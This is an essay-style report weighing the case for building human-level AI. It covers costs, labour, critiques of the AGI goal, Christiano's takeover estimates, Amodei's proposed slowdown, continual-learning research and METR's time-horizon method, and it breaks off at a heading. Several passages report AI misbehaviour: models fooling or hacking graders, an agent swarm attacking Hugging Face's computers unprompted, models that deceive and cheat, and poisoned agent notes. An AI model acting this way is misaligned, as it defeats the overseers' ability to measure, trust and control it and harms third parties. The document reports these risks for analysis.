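Klotz also questions whether general intelligence is worth having. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for about 450 million years without it, roughly 1,500 times as long as humans so far, while humans already face dangers of their own making. Klotz thinks that even an AI with the right goals would inherit this liability. Survival over geological time is an odd standard for a tool, since people choose tools for their usefulness. The point about self-made dangers is more relevant, though the evidence for it comes from a single species.

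Cost is another reason. A company can train one large system and then adapt it to many jobs, and some of what it learns carries over, as reading contracts helps with reading insurance policies. Suppose a general system costs $1 billion to build and $1 million to adapt to each job, while a specialised system costs $5 million per job. In millions of dollars, the general system is cheaper for n jobs if

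$$1{,}000 + n < 5n$$

which means more than 250 jobs. An economy has thousands of kinds of job, and many are too rare to justify a machine of their own.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that a system covering many unrelated tasks spends capacity on them that a specialist could devote to one. They compare it to a generalist animal, which can live in several environments but never has the ideal traits for any of them. Higher running costs can also outweigh the savings from building one general system. If that system costs one cent more per job, a job done a billion times adds $10 million, far more than the $4 million saved by not building a specialist. The cost argument therefore favors a general system for a long list of occasional jobs, but not for a few very frequent ones, such as filtering spam. It also supports breadth but gives no reason to match the particular set of abilities that people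 have.

### Doing the jobs people already do

Workers' pay is more than half of national income in most rich countries, so a machine that could do most jobs would have an enormous market. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares to the public. That is roughly a quarter of the world's annual output.

But the wage bill measures what customers pay people now, which may be far more than they would pay for machines. Genewein and colleagues expect the kinds of mental work that AI can already do to become a commodity, with many interchangeable suppliers. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. If bookkeepers earn $5 billion and rival systems can do the same work for $50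 million, competition will push the price toward $50 million, and customers will keep most of the difference. The wage bill is therefore a good reason for society to care about AGI, but a weaker reason for investors to expect wages to become revenue.

A system with human abilities also fits the tools and institutions people already have. Astra, for example, already uses ordinary software through the screen, and a robot with hands could use existing doors, stairs and kitchens. This fit makes the system easier to adopt, but a human-like design isn't always best in the long run. Hands wouldn't improve a dishwasher, for instance. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their layout.

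Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, made a broader case against imitating people in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. A machine can automate work by doing what a worker does, or augment workers by letting them do something they couldn't do before. Workers whom a machine can replace lose bargaining power, and eventually political power, to whoever controls the machine, while workers whom it augments remain necessary and can demand a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because those who lose power can't easily change the arrangement and those who gain it have no reason to.

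Brynjolfsson thinks incentives favour automation too strongly. Researchers like human performance as a target because it is easy to understand, managers find it simpler to replace a worker than to redesign the work, and American law taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. He also thinks imitating humans is unambitious. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery, tunics and carts without having to work, but they still wouldn't have had vaccines or aeroplanes, because nobody was making those for a machine to imitate.

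However, the same system can often replace some people and help others. One that drafts legal documents might replace a junior lawyer and also help tenants fight eviction when they can't afford a lawyer. Brynjolfsson doesn't oppose all automation, and its effect on wages depends on more than whether a machine resembles a worker. But his argument gets stronger as machines approach full human equivalence. An employer whose system can do nine tenths of a job still needs a person for the rest, but once the system can do the whole job, the employer can choose whether to keep anyone.

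### Faster research, and the race to get there

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay therefore also harms people. There is already evidence that AI can speed up technical work. Genewein and colleagues mention one project that translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks, and another that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

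Other parts of research are harder to speed up. Designing a drug faster does not shorten the time it takes to see whether patients in a trial recover. Some of the benefits also don't require generality, since a program that predicts protein shapes is useful to biologists even if it can do nothing else. Genewein and colleagues describe two opposing trends, in which AI contributes more and more to a field while each new advance takes more and more effort. A small difference between the two growth rates would matter greatly after a decade but is hard to measure in advance.

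AI research is a special case because its successes can improve the AI that does the research. Suppose AI takes 12 months to double the rate of progress, then 6 months to double it again, then 3, and so on. Since 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24, there would be infinitely many doublings within two years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. In practice, a shortage of chips, electricity or something else would slow progress before then, but nobody knows how soon.

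According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. His September essay says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warns that automated AI research could amplify the other dangers of AI. Automated AI research is therefore both one of the best reasons for building AGI and one of the main reasons to fear it.

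Anthropic considers powerful AI potentially dangerous but builds it because it expects that others will anyway. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, it calls this "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, companies that focus on safety should be among the leaders. This argument assumes that others would build it soon, that they would be less careful, and that a careful company can improve matters by competing. Amodei offers some evidence for the last assumption. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices.

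He admits that leading the field also speeds it up. The assumption that others will build AGI anyway is partly self-fulfilling, since every company can cite its rivals as a reason to continue. If each would stop as long as the others did, the obstacle is the lack of an agreement they could trust. Winning the race may not keep the technology from a rival government either. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, warns that China could steal a superintelligence while an American company was still developing it (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Fear of rivals is at least as good a reason to improve security and negotiate as it is to move faster.

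### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that pursuing AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and they describe six traps that this pursuit aggravates.

One problem is the *illusion of consensus*, in which people wrongly assume that they share a goal because they use the same word. A minister who hears that a company is close to AGI may imagine a machine that can do any office job, when the company's system has only scored well on abstract puzzles. A precise definition would prevent this misunderstanding. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that some supporters of AGI, including the creators of DeepMind's levels, have been open about the disagreements.

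Vague goals also *supercharge bad science*. In one example critics give, researchers found that a model could link objects with their wider visual context and presented this as evidence of "imagination". Researchers also explore their data until they find something, then describe the result as if they had set out to test it. Plenty of AI research that never mentions AGI has the same faults. One of the well-known remedies, which the newer DeepMind proposal recommends, is to test people and machines on the same private tasks.

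*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a choice about what matters as purely technical. Universal intelligence is an example, because its formula looks like plain mathematics but its weights favour some skills over others. A supporter of AGI could reply that definitions can contain value judgements as long as they state them. OpenAI's charter does this by specifying economically valuable work, which at least lets critics say what they think is missing.

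In the *goal lottery*, luck or money determines which goals succeed. The AI industry once invested heavily in expert systems, which follow rules that people write by hand, and neglected the neural networks that later worked much better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see a similar danger in the pursuit of top benchmark scores, and they doubt that even Chollet's benchmarks do more good than harm. Companies did turn one of these, ARC-AGI-3, into a marketing contest. But the lottery worked against AGI in the 1990s, and the goal's popularity now is no better evidence against it than its unpopularity was then.

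*Generality debt* arises when people use a system's flexibility as an excuse to postpone decisions. An engineer can test a pump under the conditions in which it will run, but nobody can do this for a system that is supposed to work everywhere. A hospital can still test a general-purpose computer for the job it has in mind. The postponed decisions become a problem if the hospital skips this testing because it assumes that the manufacturer has already done it.

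The last trap is *normalized exclusion*, which leaves most people and most academic disciplines out of decisions about AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite image-recognition systems that mistook Black people for gorillas, a fault that persisted more than eight years after it was discovered. They think AGI makes exclusion worse because the system is supposed to serve everyone, but only a few companies can afford the computing power. However, the same companies could exclude people just as easily while building narrow AI, and giving patients or teachers a say in how hospitals and schools use AI doesn't require abandoning AGI.

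Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can't rule out that better definitions would solve these problems, but they think that the term AGI has attracted too much hype and that a single goal for the whole field conflicts with having many specific ones. If the field must have a unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That aim is admirable but even less specific than AGI, so it would encourage the same illusion of consensus. Their case for spreading money and computing power over several goals is much stronger. It counts against making AGI the only goal of AI research, but much less against pursuing human-equivalent AGI as one clearly defined project among many.

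### What AI researchers wanted in 2025

Many researchers already disagreed with the companies' priorities. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of the field. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67 per cent of respondents came from academia and 53 per cent from North America. Seventy-six per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

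The survey also asked about the goal itself. Van der Weij reports that 23 per cent of researchers gave priority to pursuing AGI directly, while 77 per cent preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. Someone might want AGI only if the balance was acceptable, so the answers show which consideration researchers put first, not that three quarters of them rejected AGI.

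Respondents could also choose which topics to answer. AAAI (2025) warns about the bias this can cause in its chapter on robots and other embodied AI, a topic that only 31 per cent of respondents answered. If a similar share answered the question about scaling, the 76 per cent figure would represent only about 110 people.

Since then, AI systems have become far better at freelance projects and unfamiliar games. Anyone who expected current approaches to stall soon after the survey was wrong. Developers added computing power and data, which is how TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes scaling, but they also changed how models reason and built better harnesses. Genewein and colleagues estimate that improvements in algorithms make the same computing power go about three times as far each year, mostly through many small changes. Whether the 76 per cent were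 right depends partly on how many small changes an approach can undergo before it counts as a new one. Companies have mostly acted on the priority that 23 per cent chose.

### Is human level a place to stop?

Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will stop at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. They define AGI as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology.

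They expect progress to continue because computers have advantages that brains don't. A hospital that trains an excellent doctor has one excellent doctor. A company with an excellent AI doctor could copy it along with its memories, run the copies faster and let them pool their experience. All of this gets easier as computing power grows. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth factors, for better hardware, more investment and better algorithms:

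$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

They round this down to tenfold. If the trend continued, an industry that could run one million human-level systems this year could run 100 million in two years.

Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of copies, so a large and well-organised enough workforce of human-level systems might qualify even if no single member was better than a person. Making each system smarter is a separate step. It could come from more computing power, new methods or AI that improves itself, and any of these might run into obstacles. Genewein and colleagues also accept that AGI may turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

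There may never be a day when AI is exactly level with people. AI capabilities are uneven, so by the time a system's weakest ability reaches the human level, its strongest ones may be far beyond it. The first human-equivalent AGI would therefore already be superhuman at many things, as current systems are. No known obstacle to progress lies exactly at the human level, so AI would probably stop there only if people decided to stop it.

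### Christiano's warning

Christiano helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military (quoted at length in Wells (2026), *Driverless*).

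He puts the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he puts the risk over three years near 50 per cent if the companies fail to act. Patel gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If only such a system could take over, the one-year figures imply that it would do so about 30 per cent of the time.

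Developers train AI systems by rewarding them for high scores from some kind of grader, and a system can get a high score either by doing the task well or by fooling the grader. A more capable system is better at both. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution themselves while they are rapidly improving one another, which is also when people would find them hardest to supervise.

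This seemed less hypothetical after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026. Amodei writes that the attacks had nothing to do with the agents' task, that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and that they tried to hack the grader judging their performance. The agents did little damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

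Christiano's percentages are only an informed person's judgement, since there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. They are hard to dismiss as marketing, though, because when he joined the board he wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton, who spoke at the same event, also thinks that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

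Another reply is that abandoning AGI wouldn't remove the danger. Participants in discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) broadly agreed that the risks grow with a system's reasoning and autonomy and don't depend on a single milestone. A system that was superhuman at hacking and mediocre at everything else could do enormous harm.

Christiano's proposal is narrower than abandoning AGI. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, though they could still use the systems they already have. His proposal also suggests that some human abilities are much more dangerous to reproduce than others. An AI system that does AI research builds the next generation of AI, unlike one that keeps books. Since people can learn to do AI research, a fully human-equivalent system could do it too. Anyone who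 wants a system for bookkeeping but not for AI research has to aim for less than full equivalence or restrict the system's use.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei proposes restricting this use of AI temporarily. His September essay sets out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the dangers of AI models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could use the extra time to learn why they do it and how to prevent it.

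The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic will begin by voluntarily waiting 14 days, and it is delaying part of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely.

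Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour is no help and the driver needs to stop. Others distrust the person making the proposal. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, especially under the guidance of a company that is winning. When Amodei called for stricter rules in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Asking for a law partly answers Karpf's objection, since governments would enforce the limits, but Anthropic would still have helped write them.

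Häggström is right that the voluntary wait is short. He supposes six more generations of models would be enough to reach a dangerous level once AI is improving itself. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models. Amodei thinks it would take an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. The legal wait would come closer to that, at 360 to 540 days over six generations, but only if Anthropic's competitors, including those in China, also had to wait.

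## Remembering and learning on the job

A system that took over a person's job would have to keep learning after it started, because much of what a worker needs to know is specific to one workplace, such as which supplier always sends the same invoice twice. Continual learning is the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skill from experience after the original training, without losing earlier knowledge.

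Suppose a company hires Maya to process half its invoices and gives the other half to an AI agent. In week one, each pays a $6,200 bill as soon as it arrives, and their supervisor explains that any invoice above $5,000 needs a second signature from the finance office. In week three, the company raises the limit to $8,000. In week six, the supervisor tests them both with another $6,200 invoice, which no longer needs a second signature, and a $9,000 repair that the supplier has billed as two invoices of $4,500. To handle both cases correctly, a worker has to remember the correction, replace the old limit and understand what the rule is for.

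The correction takes the supervisor ten minutes, and Maya needs it only once if she remembers it. If the agent forgets it overnight and a large invoice comes in every working day, the supervisor spends 50 minutes a week repeating it, or 40 hours over a 48-week working year. Offices have hundreds of rules like this, so a worker who never retains them can easily take more time to supervise than they save.

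A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how strongly its units affect one another. Developers usually freeze the weights before releasing the model, so a conversation with the supervisor doesn't change them. That is why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

### Four places to keep a correction

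The quickest place to put the correction is the context, which is the text the model is reading as it works. This needs no training, and the agent can follow the rule in its next reply. GPT-6 Astra learned each ARC-AGI-3 game this way. But a context has a maximum length, and its contents are gone when the session ends. Long contexts are also expensive, because the model has to take the whole history into account every time. If each task adds 5,000 words and the agent rereads everything before each of 200 tasks, the number of words it reads is

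$$5{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 199) = 99.5 \text{ million}$$

although the history itself is only about a million words long. Providers can save some of the intermediate calculations, which makes rereading cheaper, but the bill still grows faster than the amount of work. When the context is full, the harness usually condenses or drops the oldest part, and that could include the correction from week one.

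Stored notes last longer. The harness saves a line about the $5,000 limit in a file and puts it back into the context when it seems relevant. Notes take few resources, the supervisor can read and correct them, and every other copy of the agent can use them the same day. However, the agent may not think the remark is worth writing down, or the search may not find it later, since a $4,500 invoice gives no obvious reason to look up a rule about bigger ones. After week three, the file may contain both limits. An agent can also apply a note too widely. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a coding agent with a shared memory can apply a rule for fixing one kind of bug to unrelated kinds.

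Notes help overall. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds of work spread across simulated days, and every form of memory beat having none. But adding a separate memory system to the one already in the harness made results worse in 11 of 50 comparisons.

Developers can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, or 16 million in all, a common kind of adapter adds the product of two thin tables, one of 4,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,000, which together contain only 64,000 numbers. With its own adapter, the company's agent wouldn't need to look the rule up. But training takes many examples, so someone first has to turn the supervisor's one sentence into practice invoices. If each procedure has its own adapter, the harness has to choose the right one, and if developers keep retraining a single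 adapter instead, later lessons can overwrite earlier ones.

Changing the main weights allows a model to store the most new knowledge and lets that knowledge influence everything the model does. When many customers share the same weights, however, the model could apply one company's limit to another company whose limit is $20,000. Giving each customer a private copy of the whole model would avoid this but cost much more. Finding and removing a single fact among billions of weights is also much harder than deleting a note. The most serious problem is that training a model on something new can destroy abilities it already had.

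### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call this destruction catastrophic forgetting. *Always-On Agents* (2026) traces its discovery to 1989 work by McCloskey and Cohen. The forgetting happens because a model uses the same weights for many tasks.

A simple program for paying invoices might have only two weights, one that applies to every invoice and one that applies only to large ones. For each invoice, it adds up the weights that apply, then pays immediately if the total is positive or requires a second signature if the total is negative. At first the weights are 0.8 and 0, so it pays every invoice immediately.

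Developers now train the program on large invoices only, with a target of −1. The total for a large invoice is 0.8, so it has to fall by 1.8. Both weights affect the total equally, so training lowers each by 0.9. The program now handles large invoices correctly, but the weight for all invoices has dropped to −0.1, so it also requires a second signature for a $12 box of staples. Training didn't correct this mistake because it included no small invoices.

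| | Weight for all invoices | Weight for large ones | Small invoice | Large invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 (pay) | 0.8 (pay) |
| After training on large invoices | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 (ask) | −1.0 (ask) |
| After training on both kinds | 0.8 | −1.8 | 0.8 (pay) | −1.0 (ask) |

The bottom row shows the effect of replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside regularisation and distillation. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, such as the weight for all invoices. Distillation trains the new version of a model to keep giving the old version's answers. In a real model, tasks overlap in ways nobody can list in advance, so developers can't be sure which old examples to replay or which weights to protect.

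Continual learning already works in some narrow systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested it on five years of data from the engineering company Bosch. Across 25 product configurations, the models had to learn about new products without getting worse at predicting maintenance for older ones. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives. But those models made only one kind of prediction, whereas an office agent has to retain many kinds of knowledge and skill, such as tax law, manners and Portuguese, while it learns about signatures.

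### Google's sleep framework

In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* introduced a method for language models that borrows from how people are thought to consolidate memories. During sleep, the brain replays recent experiences and gradually moves them into more stable storage.

In the version that Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Language Models Need Sleep*, the model has several blocks of weights that change at different speeds. While the model is "awake", the fast blocks adapt to new material. Before a fast block changes again and loses what it has learned, the model stops taking in material and goes to "sleep". It activates a few fresh weights in a slower block and freezes the rest, so that new knowledge can't overwrite the block's older weights. It trains the fresh weights until it gives the same answers as before without relying on the fast block's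 old contents, then clears temporary additions from the fast block to make room.

The model then "dreams", meaning it writes practice material about what it has just learned. It trains separate copies of itself on samples of this material and learns to write more of the kind that improves them. A useful dream about the invoice rule might be a question about a large repair bill that arrives in two halves.

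In one experiment, the model studied a passage and then answered questions about it without looking at the text. It got 31.9 per cent right before studying, 33.4 per cent after ordinary training on the passage and 48.9 per cent after the full sleep process. Without dreaming, the step in which the model writes its own practice material, it got only 35.7 per cent, so the practice material accounted for most of the improvement. SEAL, an earlier method that also has a model write its own training material, scored 46.7 per cent.

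Another experiment used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from the models' training. A model relying on its context could translate from either language if it learned only that one, but lost most of this ability when it learned the two in succession. With three stages of consolidation, a model kept nearly all of it. This is closer to what office work requires, since Maya doesn't forget the signature rule when she learns how to book travel.

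The experiments used small models, which could answer only half the questions on text they had just studied. Most supervisors would worry about a human worker who did that poorly. The method also uses up more weights with every sleep. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building spare weights into the model and unlocking them gradually, but a model that worked for long enough would still run out.

### A model that edits its own weights

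The sleep framework still relies on training. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, did without it. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, along with its graded answers to some maths problems and a programming session in which it could make changes. The model could run itself up to 20 times to diagnose its failures and test its edits, but the software blocked the calculations that training uses. One tool in the session made edits of the form

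$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

Here W is a table of weights, u is a direction in the model's internal activity, and α is the fraction by which the edit reduces the table's contribution in that direction. If u corresponded to the model's tendency to repeat itself and α were 0.2, the table would contribute a fifth less to that tendency.

The model's best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 unseen problems. Before the edit, the model often got stuck, and on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. Fewer answers reached the limit after the edit, so the improvement seems to have come more from getting stuck less often than from learning mathematics.

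Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy rose without ever falling over eight consecutive sessions. This is true of the version in use, but every session started from the original weights, and in five of them the model withdrew its edit. A better edit replaced an earlier one without building on it, whereas Maya's lessons in week six build on those of week one.

They also overwrote part of a copy of the model with random noise, and the copy then solved none of the maths problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt, and it found the fault and repaired the copy. The repaired copy solved 33 per cent of the problems and recovered 83 per cent of the original accuracy on image tasks. Smaller models in the same family were much worse at editing themselves. One with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

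An invoice agent might use this method to weaken a tendency to pay too quickly. These experiments didn't test whether the method could also teach the agent a new fact, such as the $8,000 limit.

### Measuring what experience adds

If the agent passes in week six, the supervisor still can't tell whether it learned anything, because a strong model might guess that split invoices are suspicious without having heard of the rule. To find out, the supervisor would have to give the same invoices to a copy of the agent without the six weeks of experience.

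Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, make this comparison. They define gain as the reward that a system earns with its accumulated experience minus the reward it earns on the same problems from a fresh start. To compare different kinds of task, they divide the gain by the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{r_{\text{experienced}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

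If the agent handled 40 per cent of invoices correctly from a fresh start and 55 per cent with experience, its normalised gain would be 15/60, or 25 per cent.

The benchmark has 301 problems in six series, including fixing software, forecasting sales and playing poker against an opponent with a predictable weakness. In one series, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher if it uses fewer exploratory searches. The database has obscure labels, and it lists prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. A system that remembers these details can make fewer searches later. Halfway through, the database changes, as the company's limit did, and some of what the system learned becomes wrong.

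The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page listed these normalised gains in late November 2026:

| How the system remembers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | 18.9% | 24.1% | 3.6% |
| Notepad that the model maintains | 15.6% | 18.2% | 8.1% |
| Mem0 (retrieves relevant facts) | 22.4% | | |
| ACE (maintains a playbook of lessons) | 7.7% | | |
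| The developer's own coding harness | 12.0% | 24.1% | |

The best systems therefore achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The leaderboard only partly supports this, because Mem0 beat the full history with GPT-5.4 and the notepad beat it with Gemini. ACE cost about $63 per run, compared with $18 for Mem0, and gained much less.

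All the models on the leaderboard date from April 2026 or earlier, so the scores may understate what newer systems can do. Snorkel AI is working on human scores, but until they exist, nobody can say whether a quarter is far below what Maya would manage.

Gain combines two abilities that often conflict. Plasticity is how well a system learns from new experience, and stability is how well it retains what it has learned. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) measures plasticity by how much an update improves performance on the current task, and stability by how much it changes average performance on earlier tasks. Asawa and colleagues measure stability by the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when only older experience can help, and plasticity by the gain after feedback in the new conditions. When the limit rises to $8,000, a stable agent still sends invoices above the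 limit to the finance office for signature, and a plastic one soon stops sending it $6,200 invoices.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so most of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Systems also often reached a wrong conclusion early and kept it despite feedback.

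Some tests can't detect learning because their tasks have too little in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary series of coding, research and language reasoning tasks with controlled series, in which later tasks reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. The ordinary series barely distinguished between memory designs, while the controlled series revealed clear differences in plasticity. On ordinary series and unfamiliar tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. The supervisor should therefore include some unrelated work in week six, to check that the agent hasn't started wrongly asking for second signatures on holiday requests.

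*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closest to Maya's situation. Its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, each consist of five assignments that build on one another. One task begins with working out which bug fixes affect a company's computer chip and ends with writing warnings for customers. An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, 27 on average, before it can move on to the next assignment. The agents kept notes and other records between assignments, while their weights stayed fixed. Even with feedback and a second attempt, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and 28 of the 120 tasks.

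Those scores are weaker evidence of failure to learn than they seem. A system with a steady 75 per cent chance of passing each assignment would finish

$$0.75^5 \approx 24\%$$

of the tasks, almost exactly the 23 per cent that Opus 5 finished. The exam measures ability and learning together, and its creators acknowledge that separating them would take a further comparison in which the agent starts each task afresh.

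### Are longer contexts and better notes enough?

People also rely on manuals, diaries and colleagues' memories, so it seems unfair to forbid an AI agent from using notes. Human equivalence concerns what a system can do, so if the agent handles both invoices correctly in week six, it doesn't matter whether the rule was in a file or in its weights. The rule is only a sentence long. Contexts may also keep getting longer and cheaper, and models may get better at deciding what to write down and when to look it up.

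The case for changing the weights is that much of what experienced workers know can't be put into words. After a few years, Maya may notice that an invoice looks wrong before she can say why, just as a pianist can play a piece without being able to explain every movement. Someone who owned all the right books but had never practised couldn't do either. Room for notes in the context is also limited, and an agent can't look something up unless it realises there is something to look up. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that storing notes only moves the conflict between stability and plasticity. The new limit no longer overwrites the old one in the weights, but the two can still interfere when the agent retrieves them.

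Continual Learning Bench can't settle the dispute, because Asawa and colleagues tested only systems that keep what they learn in contexts and notes. These systems scored low, so they have a lot of room for improvement, but changing the weights might do no better. In the sleep experiments, changing the weights did beat relying on the context, but with much smaller models. A fair test would compare two copies of the same leading model on cases like the split invoice, after giving both the same six weeks of experience and the same budget, one with notes and the other with training.

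Notes are probably enough for explicit rules, as long as the agent reliably finds them and removes the outdated ones. The argument for changing the weights is stronger for skills that come from long practice, and a fully human-equivalent system would need those skills too.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

If the company tested its agent thoroughly before week one but the agent's weights have changed every night since, the company is running a different system by week six, and the original test results may no longer apply. The agent can lose its caution as easily as it can forget Portuguese, so while learning to process invoices faster, it might also have stopped questioning suspicious ones.

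Testing each update helps only if the test covers what has changed. Fan and colleagues checked some of their model's edits on reserved maths problems before the model could submit them. This check is a sensible way to catch an edit that ruins the model's mathematics, but it could easily miss one that makes the model more likely to help with fraud. The outside evaluations that Amodei proposes have a similar limitation, because they apply only to the version that the evaluators tested.

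Even if its weights are frozen, an agent with six weeks of notes can behave very differently from the same agent with an empty file. A criminal could also get a false entry into the notes by sending a fake email announcing that the limit is now $50,000. Notes are at least easy to inspect and delete.

A single bad update could reach every copy of an AI agent overnight. People also change after they are hired, and employers don't retest them every day, but people change one at a time and usually slowly. *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* (2026), from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, says that no existing research area treats how to safely add new skills to working agents as its central question.

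A company could hold back each update until the new version passes the full set of tests, and keep the old version in case something goes wrong later. If the tests took a week, a correction made on Monday would reach the agent's weights the following Monday at the earliest, and the agent would have to rely on a note of the correction until then.

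## Carrying out long tasks dependably

Much paid work consists of long projects, such as closing a company's yearly accounts, where an early mistake can spoil all the later work that depends on it. An agent needs both the ability to finish such a project and dependability, which means succeeding consistently and doing little damage when it fails. Most published measurements concern ability, and the best known is METR's time horizon.

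### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, it counts as a 2-hour task.

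The agent then tries each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

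A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could share them out. METR also warns that its specialists are new to each project, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knew it would often be quicker.

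### Twenty-seven hours

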